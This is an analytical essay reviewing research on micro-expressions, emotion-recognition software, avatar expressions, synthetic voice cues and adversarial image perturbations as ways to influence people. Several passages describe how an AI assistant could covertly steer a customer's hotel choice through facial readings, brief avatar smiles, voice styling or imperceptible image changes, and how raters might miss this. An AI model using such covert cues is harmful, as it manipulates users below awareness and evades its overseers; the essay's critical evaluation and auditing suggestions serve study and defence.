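Micro-expressions can reveal a liar only if lying causes an emotion, the emotion shows on the face, the liar cannot suppress it, and an observer can read it. Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, finds problems at every step. Burgoon prefers a rival theory, that liars stiffen and move less, but the figures that count most against micro-expressions come from other laboratories.

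Lying can cause guilt, fear, relief, or pleasure at getting away with it. Liars may feel nothing in particular when little is at stake. Honest people can be afraid too, for instance of not being believed.

Facial expressions also correspond only loosely to feelings. In one experiment, people watched the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Of the 14 who said they felt only disgust, one made the facial movements that Ekman's coding system assigns to disgust. Both people who reported fear made the expected movements, but none of the 11 who reported surprise did. Other researchers found that people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one.

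The claim that people cannot fully control their faces has better support. Liars who tried not to move their eyebrows or the corners of their mouths did not entirely succeed. In televised appeals for missing relatives, liars showed traces of happiness, but those expressions lasted nearly a second or more. Stephen Porter and colleagues examined 1,711 expressions from people hiding their emotions and found no micro-expression that involved both the upper and lower face. Only a quarter of participants showed a partial one.

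Micro-expressions are also rare. In 2008 Porter and Leanne ten Brinke filmed people who looked at emotional pictures and responded with a genuine or false expression. Only 2% of about 700 expressions were micro-expressions, and they came from 22% of the participants. In the televised appeals, Porter and ten Brinke counted six micro-expressions among the liars and eight among the genuine relatives. The two groups were about the same size, so if a speaker is equally likely to be lying or honest, the estimated chance of a lie after a micro-expression is 6 in 14, or 43%. With so few cases, the difference between the groups could easily be chance, but these counts give no reason to treat a micro-expression as a sign of lying.

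### Training people to see them

People can learn to recognise micro-expressions. Carolyn Hurley, of the US Transportation Security Administration, trained 306 people and tested them immediately, then again after three and six weeks. Their recognition improved most when a knowledgeable instructor explained the expressions and gave them practice and feedback.

Better emotion recognition does not seem to help people detect lies. *Veracity judgement, not accuracy* compared training in recognising emotions with bogus training and no training, and found no effect on judgements of who was lying.

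The largest attempt to use such training was at American airports. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026), the Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on a programme that taught staff to look for 94 signs of bad intentions, including micro-expressions. Burgoon cites testimony to Congress that 0.6% of 61,000 passenger referrals in 2011 and 2012, or about 370, led to an arrest. This result doesn't support the use of micro-expressions, but it is a poor test of them because they were only one kind of sign among many.

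Supporters of the method now make a more cautious claim. Paul Ekman Group's *Deception Detection* says that no single expression proves a lie and that an observer should first learn how a person normally behaves, then look for several clues in the face, voice, body and words. It is fair to object that participants in a training experiment who judge strangers have no such baseline and cannot ask follow-up questions. But the company still ranks micro-expressions among the most effective behaviours to monitor. If they need confirmation from so many other clues, someone has to show that they add information that those clues don't provide.

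Matsumoto and Hwang argue instead that earlier researchers defined micro-expressions too narrowly. Ordinary spontaneous expressions last at least half a second, so they count anything up to that length. They told 77 people either to take a $100 cheque or only to look at it, and a man in a security uniform questioned each of them beforehand. Two experts who did not know who was lying coded the faces. This table gives the number of people who showed at least one negative expression while answering the three questions to which the would-be thieves had to lie:

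| Length of expression | Liars, of 40 | Truth-tellers, of 36 | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 seconds | 1 | 0 | 49% |
| Up to 0.3 seconds | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Up to 0.4 seconds | 12 | 0 | 63% |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 19 | 3 | 68% |
| Up to 1 second | 33 | 10 | 78% |
| 0.5 to 6 seconds | 33 | 14 | 72% |
| 1 to 6 seconds | 15 | 7 | 58% |

Calling everyone a liar would have been right 53% of the time, so 68% is an improvement. But the best result came from including expressions of up to a second, many of which are ordinary expressions by Matsumoto and Hwang's own definition. Micro-expressions in Ekman's original sense hardly occurred. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that nervous liars show more negative emotion than it is that very brief expressions are especially revealing. Matsumoto and Hwang tried several cut-offs and call the study exploratory. They also work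 for Humintell, which sells training of this kind, and they did not test whether trainees could spot the expressions.

Even if the result held up exactly, it would be of little use at a checkpoint. If 10 out of 100,000 passengers were planning a crime, stopping everyone who showed a negative expression of up to half a second would catch about five of them, along with about 8,300 honest passengers.

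### What recognition software scores

Software now recognizes micro-expressions well on the standard tests, which use short clips from collections such as CASME II and SAMM. *Adaptive Fusion Network with Temporal-Ranked and Motion-Intensity Dynamic Images for Micro-expression Recognition* (2025) reports 94.0% accuracy on CASME II and 82.5% on SAMM.

Accuracy can be misleading when some emotions are much more common than others. If a test had 80 clips of disgust and 20 of fear, a program that always answered "disgust" would be 80% accurate. Researchers therefore also report F1 for each emotion:

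F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's "fear" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the fear clips that it labels as fear. The program that always answers "disgust" would score 0.89 for disgust and 0 for fear, an average of 0.44. By this measure, the 2025 system scored 0.90 on CASME II but only 0.67 on SAMM, so it must have done poorly on some emotions. *STAG* (2026) did better on SAMM, scoring 0.92 with three categories and 0.82 with five. It scored 0.78 on CASME II with five categories.

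These scores come from clips already cut to the right moment, so they do not carry over directly to a video call. *Making the Invisible Visible* (Yin, Butaslac and colleagues) describes finding micro-expressions in long, natural recordings as the main obstacle to practical use. A ten-minute call contains 1,200 half-second stretches. If software raised a false alarm on 1% of them, it would report 12 micro-expressions that never happened, while the call might contain only one or two real ones.

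Ordinary video also misses a lot. Gemini Live processes one frame a second, so an expression that lasts 1/5 of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a frame, and a single frame would not show the movement. Many research recordings use high-speed cameras, some at 200 frames a second.

### From movement to feeling

The same feeling can produce different faces, and better cameras and software would not solve that problem. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The numbers look precise, but nobody can check them against what she felt. A Canon subsidiary later fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened for a smile. The doors only had to detect the smile, and an employee could fake one to get to her desk.

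Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), who build recognition software, acknowledge in *SAC²-Net* that facial movements do not correspond one-to-one with emotions. Anger, fear, disgust and sadness can involve overlapping movements. A recognition score measures how often a program's output matches the label on a clip, so even a program with a perfect score will be wrong about what a person felt if the label is wrong.

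Yin and colleagues propose displaying the results in augmented-reality glasses, as a word for the other person's emotion, lines that trace the facial movement, or an exaggerated version of the expression. They hope this will increase empathy, and plan a first test with recordings that human experts have labelled. The lines would be the safest choice, since they show only a movement. A caption such as "disgust" could be wrong and start an argument between friends.

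An assistant trained on hotel bookings could learn to offer a discount or change the subject when a customer briefly tightens her lips after hearing a price, if people who do this tend to leave without booking. The company would not need to know what she feels. Even a weak link between lip-tightening and bookings could be profitable across millions of conversations, because a mistaken discount does far less harm than a mistaken arrest. So micro-expressions could be useful for persuasion even though they have failed as lie detectors. However, ordinary expressions, pauses and tone of voice last longer and are easier to record, so a model would probably learn more from them.

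Raters would have trouble detecting this use of a customer's face, because the assistant's reply could look normal. An auditor could give the assistant the same words with different faces and check whether the offer changed. The European Union restricts some uses of emotion recognition, but those restrictions might not cover a system that predicts bookings directly from facial movements without identifying an emotion.

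### Digital humans with micro-expressions

*Microexpressions in Digital Humans* (Tastemirova, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested whether brief expressions on an artificial face affect people. The face showed happiness and anger, each at a normal intensity and at an extreme intensity that a human face can't produce.

In the first experiment, a digital customer-service representative answered a complaint with the words "I'd be happy to help". The emotion on its face affected how trustworthy people found it (p = 0.001) but not how sincere (p = 0.88). Intensity had the opposite pattern, affecting sincerity (p = 0.04) but not trust (p = 0.70). The supplement to *Microexpressions in Digital Humans* reports enough statistics to estimate the size of the effect on trust. The F and p values are consistent with about 350 ratings, which gives a difference between the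 happy and angry faces of about:

2 × √(F ÷ number of ratings) = 2 × √(10.5 ÷ 350) ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

That is about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale, presumably in favour of the happy face.

The experiment does not show influence below awareness. The instructions on the opening screen were to look carefully for micro-expressions, and participants could watch the video in full screen and replay it. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to an expression they are searching for. Participants may also have guessed that an angry flash was supposed to make the representative less trustworthy and answered accordingly, which would be a demand effect.

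The second experiment is closer to the hotel booking. Participants had to find a sales assistant for a business, and a recruiter introduced two applicants. Both the emotion (p = 0.026) and its intensity (p = 0.046) affected people's stated intention to hire, and the results for their general evaluation of applicants were similar. The published figures imply between 400 and 1,500 ratings, so each effect on hiring was probably between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. None of these effects would remain significant after correcting for the 14 tests in the analysis. The experiment also compared happy faces with angry ones and normal expressions with extreme ones, so it does not measure what a micro-expression adds to a neutral face. The effect on hiring is plausible, but it needs a preregistered replication that asks people, after they have decided, what they saw.

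In *When Digital Human Avatars Emote, Users Pull Back*, Georgiadis, Giakoumis and colleagues warn that avatars that display emotions such as happiness, sadness or anger may lose users' trust. A developer could see this as a reason to prefer expressions too brief for users to notice, though nobody has shown that these avoid this loss of trust.

### Producing and detecting a brief expression

Making a convincing micro-expression is harder than making an avatar smile. Tastemirova and colleagues used an image-animation program to produce a usable happy micro-expression, but the sad one looked more like anger. A second program copied micro-expressions from real people so faintly that the differences were hardly noticeable.

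Jammal and Sharf (2026), in *MEGMAG*, explain that animation models learn mainly from ordinary expressions and may treat very small movements as noise. Their method works around this in three steps:

1. Software exaggerates the movements in a video of a real micro-expression until they resemble an ordinary expression.
2. An existing animation model copies the exaggerated movements onto a new face.
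3. More software shrinks the movements back to their natural size.

They tested the results with recognition software trained only on real micro-expressions. For their best version on one dataset, the software correctly classified expressions as positive, negative or surprised 53% of the time, compared with 45% without the extra steps. When every category counted equally, the score was 43%, against 33% for guessing. Some of the errors came from the software itself, but the generated expressions were evidently not easy to tell apart. Ordinary animation models tend to lose such small movements, so an avatar would probably show micro-expressions only if a developer added them on purpose.

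An expression lasting 1/5 of a second takes up six frames of video at 30 frames a second, so it would survive ordinary playback better than a word hidden in a single frame. It would also be harder for software to flag, because the face moves smoothly into and out of it and no frame differs sharply from its neighbours. Most such expressions would be unnoticed cues, since people can learn to see them. An expression lasting a single frame might be an unseen cue for some viewers, with the face that follows acting as a mask.

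Raters who watch an avatar at normal speed would probably miss a brief smile that appears whenever the avatar names the second hotel. They could slow the recording down, as Haggard and Isaacs did. At a quarter of normal speed, a smile of 1/5 of a second lasts 4/5 of a second, about as long as an ordinary smile, but a ten-minute conversation takes 40 minutes to check. If the developer keeps a log of the instructions that move the avatar's face, an auditor could search it for movements shorter than half a second without watching the video.

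## Synthetic voices that change what listeners choose

When an assistant reads out two hotels in Lisbon, it has to say each name at some pitch, pace and loudness, even if it has no face to show micro-expressions. Researchers have tested whether changing these vocal features alters what people choose, and their results range from almost no effect to a twentyfold increase.

### What listeners infer from a voice

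*Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) reviews research that links lower pitch with competence, dominance and attractiveness, most consistently in men. People remember information best when it is spoken at a moderate pace of about 180 words a minute. According to *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025), people tend to rate faster speakers as more convincing, reliable and competent.

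These findings don't establish how to make a voice trustworthy. Leschanowsky and colleagues also cite evidence that a higher pitch can make a speaker more credible. They cite a 1979 study for the claim that fast speakers sound more empathic, but *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study when describing slow speech as empathetic. The best voice probably depends on the speaker, the listener's culture and the task.

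Recordings suggest that English speakers stress important words mainly by making them louder and longer, although textbooks usually say they do it by changing pitch. Voice quality is harder to describe. It includes roughness, which engineers measure partly by how much the loudness varies from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next.

Leschanowsky and colleagues used a speech model that gives direct control over timing. It works in four steps:

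1. The model converts the text into phonemes, the separate sounds of the language.
2. A neural network predicts how long each phoneme should last, in frames of about 12 milliseconds.
3. The model uses these durations to build a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment.
4. A second network, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

To make one word 20% faster, a developer divides its predicted durations by 1.2. A 60-frame word shrinks to 50 frames, or from about 0.70 seconds to 0.58, and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Developers steer other models with written instructions, and those models set the pitch and timing automatically.

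### Slowing down to be polite

A written instruction can have effects its author did not intend. People tend to speak more slowly when they want to be polite. Japanese speakers slow down when they use honorific forms, and Catalan speakers when they ask a stranger for something. Rabin and colleagues tested whether AI voices do the same. They had 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices each read a 105-word passage ten times in a "polite and formal" manner and ten times in a "casual and informal" one, for a total of 440 recordings. The instructions did not mention pace.

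All 22 voices read more slowly on average when asked to be polite. The difference was statistically significant for all of Google's voices and eight of OpenAI's. Google's voices averaged 45.7 seconds for the polite reading and 36.3 for the casual one, a difference of 26%. OpenAI's averaged 35.5 and 32.9 seconds, a difference of 8%.

Rabin and colleagues emphasise the large effect sizes and suggest that AI may follow the convention more consistently than people do. But these values of Cohen's d are high partly because a synthetic voice varies little when it repeats the same text. Google's Charon slowed by 15.7 seconds and OpenAI's Nova by 3.5, yet both have a d of about 4.2. The difference in seconds better indicates what a listener would hear.

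The models probably learned the link between politeness and slower speech from their training recordings. Rabin and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone programmed it explicitly, though they did not examine how either company trained its models. The experiment also can't separate politeness from formality, and because it had no neutral reading, it can't show whether the polite voices slowed down or the casual ones sped up.

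The study by Rabin and colleagues shows that a simple request for a manner of speaking can also change vocal features that the request does not mention. A hotel company that asks for a "reassuring" voice may get a slower pace, a lower pitch and longer pauses without having chosen any of them. Rabin and colleagues measured recordings, not listeners' responses, so the study provides no evidence that the slower voices were more persuasive.

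### An authoritative voice in Mandarin

The largest reported effects on choice come from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 36 Chinese adults (average age 22.6) recruited through chains of acquaintances. They used a mock website that either helped them shop or answered factual questions. A commercial speech engine produced a female Mandarin voice in a neutral style and five others: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each of the five had a normal and an exaggerated version.

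In one task, participants listened to several options and clicked on one. The researchers had chosen a target option in advance and gave it the styled voice. In the question-answering version, the target was false. This table gives the share of participants who chose the target:

| Task and style | Neutral voice | Normal version of the style |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% |
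| Questions, authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Questions, emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Questions, friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

Exaggerating the authoritative voice raised the shopping figure to 61.7% but left the question-answering figure almost unchanged at 76.4%.

In other tasks, participants gave ratings on seven-point scales. The changes were smaller and sometimes the opposite of what a manipulator would want. An emotional voice raised intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76. When the site answered questions, a friendly voice lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. Some participants said the friendly voice sounded like a sales pitch.

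### Whether effects this large are credible

Zhang and colleagues describe the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so large mainly because the starting percentage is so low. The three shopping percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If those were the counts, the 95% confidence interval for the neutral voice would run from about 0.1% to 15%. With a true figure of 15%, the increase would be fourfold instead of twentyfold.

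Still, chance could hardly explain a rise from 1 choice in 34 to 21, though the sound of the voice may not have been the cause. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the wording to suit each style, so participants may have responded partly to different words. The content also changed from round to round. The researchers rotated it among participants, which should even out the differences, but with only 36 people some could remain. If the target was one of three equally attractive options, about a third of people would pick it in a neutral voice. The 2.9% figure suggests that the product was unappealing, and a more appealing one in another round would have attracted more choices in any voice.

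The styled voice also made the target stand out from options in a neutral voice. Participants may have chosen it because it caught their attention, or because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to (a demand effect). Ruling out the first explanation would require a target voice that was different but not authoritative. The friendly voice partly meets this requirement. It raised choices of the target by 21 percentage points in the question-answering task, compared with 55 for the authoritative voice, so standing out probably accounts for some but not all of the effect.

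Each participant heard the neutral, normal and exaggerated versions in different rounds. This design reduces noise by comparing people with themselves, but it also lets participants compare the voices. One participant wondered at first whether they had misheard, but by the second time was sure there were several voices.

The style names don't reliably describe what participants heard. The normal authoritative voice averaged 238 hertz, less than a semitone below the neutral voice's 248. The friendly voice was supposed to be higher than neutral but averaged 225 hertz, lower than both. The authoritative voice was also slower and rougher than the neutral one, so the experiment can't show which of these features mattered.

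Zhang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that the manipulations often succeeded without conscious detection. When asked afterwards, participants identified the styles correctly 76.1% of the time. In interviews, between 14 and 22 of the 36 participants, depending on the task, stressed that the voice had mattered, and one said that tone drives purchase decisions. Participants may not have suspected manipulation, but many heard the cue and knew that it could affect them.

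The difference between normal and exaggerated voices is closer to being a cue that listeners don't notice. In a preliminary test, 24 other people told the two apart only 55.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But across the styles in the choice tasks, the exaggerated voices were not reliably more effective than the normal ones.

### Keeping the words the same

A fairer test keeps the words the same and swaps the voices between options. Dubiel and colleagues did this with 73 Americans, who each made four choices between two meals. An older synthetic voice read one meal in each pair and a more natural neural voice read the other. Another 28 people heard only the older voice.

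People chose the neural voice's meals more often (p = 0.03), an effect Dubiel and colleagues call small to medium. The test had 146 observations from 73 people, apparently because it counted each person twice, once for their choices of the neural voice's meals and once for their choices of the other voice's meals. Counting each person once would halve the test statistic, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

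The two kinds of voice also differed in speed and clarity. The older voice spoke at 100 words a minute and the neural ones at 150 and 180, and 50 people in a separate test found the neural voices easier to understand. Participants may simply have preferred the meal whose description was easier to follow.

When participants rated seven possible influences on their choices, the voice had the lowest average rank, below ingredients, familiarity and novelty. They could hear that the voices differed, so any unawareness would be of the effect on their choices. But people who heard both kinds of voice rated the voice as more important than those who heard only one, so they may have had some idea of its influence.

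Two of the same researchers then worked on a larger, preregistered experiment that changed the speed of one word. Leschanowsky and colleagues had 594 people in Britain listen to a fitness app ask for personal data. The request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". In two of the three conditions, one of the two options was 20% faster than normal. The researchers expected the slower word to stand out, so that speeding up "Decline" would increase acceptance and speeding up "Accept" would reduce it. The requests came in three levels of intrusiveness, and people accepted them at these rates:

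| Condition | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words at normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| "Decline" faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| "Accept" faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

No difference between conditions was statistically significant. Averaged over the three levels, acceptance was 51% at normal speed, 55% with a faster "Decline" and 58% with a faster "Accept", which had been predicted to lower acceptance. After seeing this, the researchers combined the two altered conditions and found slightly more acceptance than at normal speed (p = 0.047). They advise caution, and chance alone could explain the result. With about 200 people in each condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points between two conditions, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

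### Smiling, trembling and familiar voices

People can hear a smile because it changes the sound of the voice. In an earlier experiment with a money game, people trusted agents with happy voices more than those with neutral voices, even when the agents behaved equally badly. *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence* (Torre, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a smiling voice also makes people take advice. First, 98 people rated the recordings online and found the smiling voice more positive when they heard it without a face. Visitors to a Dublin museum then ranked six objects by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. A virtual character suggested a different order, and the visitors ranked the objects again.

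Six objects form 15 pairs, and the character always disagreed with the visitor about the order of ten. The more disagreements remained at the end, the less the character had influenced the visitor. Among 597 visitors who saw and heard the character, a smile in its face, voice or both made no overall difference. Among 78 who only heard it, those who heard the smiling voice had an estimated 0.58 more disagreements left than those who heard the neutral one (95% confidence interval −0.47 to 1.63). This estimate adjusts for how trustworthy visitors found the character, so it could miss an effect that works through trust, but a simpler analysis found no effect either.

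A trembling voice might work differently, by making an AI sound vulnerable. *Empathy by Design* (Efthymiou and Hildebrand, 2024) is about how such a voice influences people's willingness to help, and Zhang and colleagues cite it in support of emotional contagion. Listeners can hear a marked tremble, but its effect would be unrecognised if they didn't realise it had made them more generous.

An assistant could also sound like the person it is talking to. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes an experiment from *Digital Lyrebirds* in which a voice chatbot spoke either in a random voice or in a clone of the participant's own. People tended to trust the clone more, whether or not they knew they were talking to a bot. This suggests that regulators could not remove the effect by requiring a label that says only "this is an AI" and not whose voice it has copied.

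### Voice against text

Leschanowsky and colleagues compared spoken and written requests in another preregistered study, in which 343 people heard or read a request for personal data and rated how likely they were to accept it. People were less willing to accept a moderately intrusive request when it was spoken (p = 0.04 after correction), but there was no reliable difference for the least and most intrusive requests. Some participants wanted text they could reread, and one said the AI voice did not inspire confidence.

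Earlier research is mixed on whether voice makes a message more persuasive. In customer service, voice demanded more mental effort and made people more critical, which weakened persuasion. In other experiments, people found spoken messages more credible than written ones, or felt more positive about a new technology after hearing it described.

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion used text alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o shifted British adults' political attitudes 2.9 percentage points more than a fixed written message did, and one with GPT-4.5 shifted them 3.6 points more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four more preregistered experiments. Both papers show that AI can persuade through text, but neither measured what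 a voice would add.

For shopping, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) is a closer comparison to Zhang and colleagues' results. When a text chatbot was free to promote sponsored products, its persuasion rate was 61.2%. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning, the rate was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the chatbot was told to hide its intention, the rate fell to 40.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, reading one option in an exaggerated authoritative voice produced a similar figure, 61.7%, without a sales conversation. The products and tasks differed, but it would be surprising if tone of voice alone could influence choices as much as a chatbot that argues for a product.

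A better test would have the same model make the same arguments in writing, in a flat voice and in an expressive voice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial with most of this design. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and it replied in text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive voice. But the comparison of voices belongs to separate research questions, and the conversations were not meant to sell anything.

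### Which voice effects go unnoticed

All the cues in these experiments were audible, so none was an unseen cue in the strict sense. The one most likely to have gone unnoticed was the 20% change in the speed of one word. In a listening test with 26 people, many could not reliably tell a slightly faster word from the original, even when they could replay both, so the researchers chose a larger change. In the main experiment, people heard only one version and were thinking about their privacy. They rated the speed of the two words as about equally important to their decision whether or not it had changed. This is consistent with their not noticing the change, but nobody asked them to identify the faster word.

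Listeners could also miss the slower pace of a polite voice, especially when the difference is 8% and they never hear the casual version. A change from an old-fashioned voice to a natural one is easier to hear, but people may not realise that it affects them. It is unclear whether listeners noticed the authoritative quality of the Mandarin voice or recognised its effect on them. Whether the cloned voice influences people below awareness depends on whether they recognise it as their own. The voice-blending experiment suggests that an assistant's voice could resemble its user's without the user knowing.

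## Images altered by neural networks to shift human judgement

A picture can carry changes too small for most people to see, whereas listeners could hear every cue in the voice experiments. If the assistant shows the woman a photograph of each hotel, someone could alter every pixel of the second photograph by a tiny, calculated amount, a change researchers call a perturbation. Researchers first used perturbations to fool image-recognition networks, which may label an altered photograph of a vase as a cat even though people still see a vase. Experiments since 2018 suggest that the same perturbations can also sway people, though far less.

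### How to compute a perturbation

An image-recognition network takes in a picture's pixel values and gives a probability for each category it knows, such as "vase" or "cat". Software can work out how a small change to any one value would affect any of these probabilities. To push a picture towards "cat", it repeats three steps:

1. For every pixel value, find out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's score for "cat".
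2. Move every value a small step in the direction that helps.
3. If a value has moved further than a fixed limit, ε, from where it started, bring it back to the limit.

Each round therefore computes:

new picture = clip(current picture + α × sign(gradient), original − ε, original + ε)

The gradient measures how the score changes with each value, α is the step size, and "clip" enforces the limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 2 no value changes by more than 0.8% of the range.

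Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If changing one value by one level in the right direction added 0.0001 to the network's score, changing every value that way by two levels would add about 39. Real networks don't add up changes so simply, but many small changes can still have a large combined effect.

Nobody can run the first step on a person's brain. However, a perturbation that fools one network often fools others that its designer had no access to, especially if the designer aimed it at several networks at once. Such a perturbation might therefore also fool people.

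### A glimpse of a cat

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gave the first good evidence that images altered to fool neural networks can also shift human judgement. The researchers altered the images to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and pressed a key to say whether it showed, for example, a cat or a dog. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 (ε = 32), an eighth of the full range, which is large enough to see.

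Any pattern laid over a photograph might cause mistakes by making it harder to read, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. A flipped perturbation is just as strong and has the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the ears and eyes it was meant to alter. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which presents the same data as its first experiment, reports a difference of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

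In another condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, people chose the category the image had been perturbed towards. Poor picture quality alone would not have made them prefer one wrong answer to the other.

Elsayed and colleagues found that people with no time limit generally still saw the original animal. In a later test, also without a time limit, 50 people confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of perturbed pictures and 8.9% of flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may arise because strong perturbations hide useful details. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also reports that common attacks mislead people who have enough time to look.

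### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with much smaller perturbations, from ε = 2 to ε = 16, and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each person answered 96 such questions, plus eight easy ones that checked their attention. The experiments differed in how the researchers made the pair:

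| Experiment | People | The two versions | Choices above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

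Each design makes up for a weakness in the others. In Experiment 2, a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like by sharpening the photograph. Experiment 3 controls for this with the flipped version, which contains the same pattern. Flipping the pattern left to right is a stricter control than flipping it upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The unflipped versions did look more distorted, but a separate check suggested that people weren't choosing on that basis.

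Experiment 4 is the most convincing. For the same pair of pictures, the researchers asked in some blocks which was more like a cat and in others which was more like a truck, and the answers changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper, brighter or stranger picture could not produce that pattern. The task was odd, though, since participants might have to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, say in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

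With ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people chose the picture that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable, with a Cohen's d of 0.18, but d depends partly on the number of questions each person answered. If each person answered 24 questions at each value of ε, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a shift of 2 points from 50% would give a d of about 0.2. More questions per person would have raised d even if the perturbations influenced people no more strongly.

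At ε = 2, the perturbation is probably an unseen cue for most people. By ε = 8, it may still go unnoticed, but people can often see it if they look for it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people who were asked to look for such pictures could pick out over 80% of them. The participants' feeling that they were guessing is consistent with influence without awareness but, as with masked words, does not prove it.

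The type of network used to generate the perturbation also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbouring patches, with self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts of it. When people chose between perturbations from the two types, they clearly preferred those from self-attention networks, which contained more edges and tended to follow the outlines of objects. People therefore seem to respond to faint traces of shape, and networks that rely more on shape may produce more effective perturbations.

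### What a two-point shift is worth

The experiments could detect such small effects because both pictures had the same obvious content. Two versions of an omelette are equally unlike a cat, so only the perturbation could guide the choice. In a choice between two hotels, differences in price, location or furniture could outweigh a perturbation. When people had to name what a single perturbed picture showed, they made few errors even at ε = 16.

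A rough calculation suggests that the effect could shrink quickly when someone already prefers one hotel. Suppose a perturbation makes someone who is exactly torn between the two book the second hotel 52% of the time. On a standard bell-curve model of choice, the same perturbation would raise a 10% chance of booking it to 10.9%. This assumes that a network can push a photograph towards "worth booking" as effectively as it pushes an omelette towards "cat", which these experiments did not test. Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone could make a politician's photograph look less trustworthy, but five years later Veerabadran and colleagues still described such uses as an open question. They also pointed out that an effect too weak to matter to one person can be reliable across a population.

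The participants were also looking hard for a difference, which someone scrolling through hotels has no reason to do. The researchers told them in the instructions that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which may have encouraged them to search for subtle clues.

### Stronger effects from robust networks

Images altered using "robust" networks can have a much larger effect on what people see. Developers make a network robust through adversarial training, in which they attack it with perturbations while it learns and teach it to give the right answer anyway. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to change the picture in more meaningful ways.

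In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to turn pictures of one animal into pictures of another. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animals. With the largest image changes used in the main experiments, they chose the target animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. When the changes were designed only to disrupt recognition of the original animal, about 90% of answers were wrong, and viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

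These changes can be substantial. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual in this research, the limit allowed an average change of about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, more than the largest ε in the side-by-side experiments. The software can also concentrate the change where it matters most. *L-WISE* (2024) uses similar perturbations to make each picture a clearer example of its own category, so that people can learn visual categories more easily. In one case, the semblance of a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground. Someone who sees that antelope is responding to a visible shape rather than a hidden cue, but she doesn't know that the software added it.

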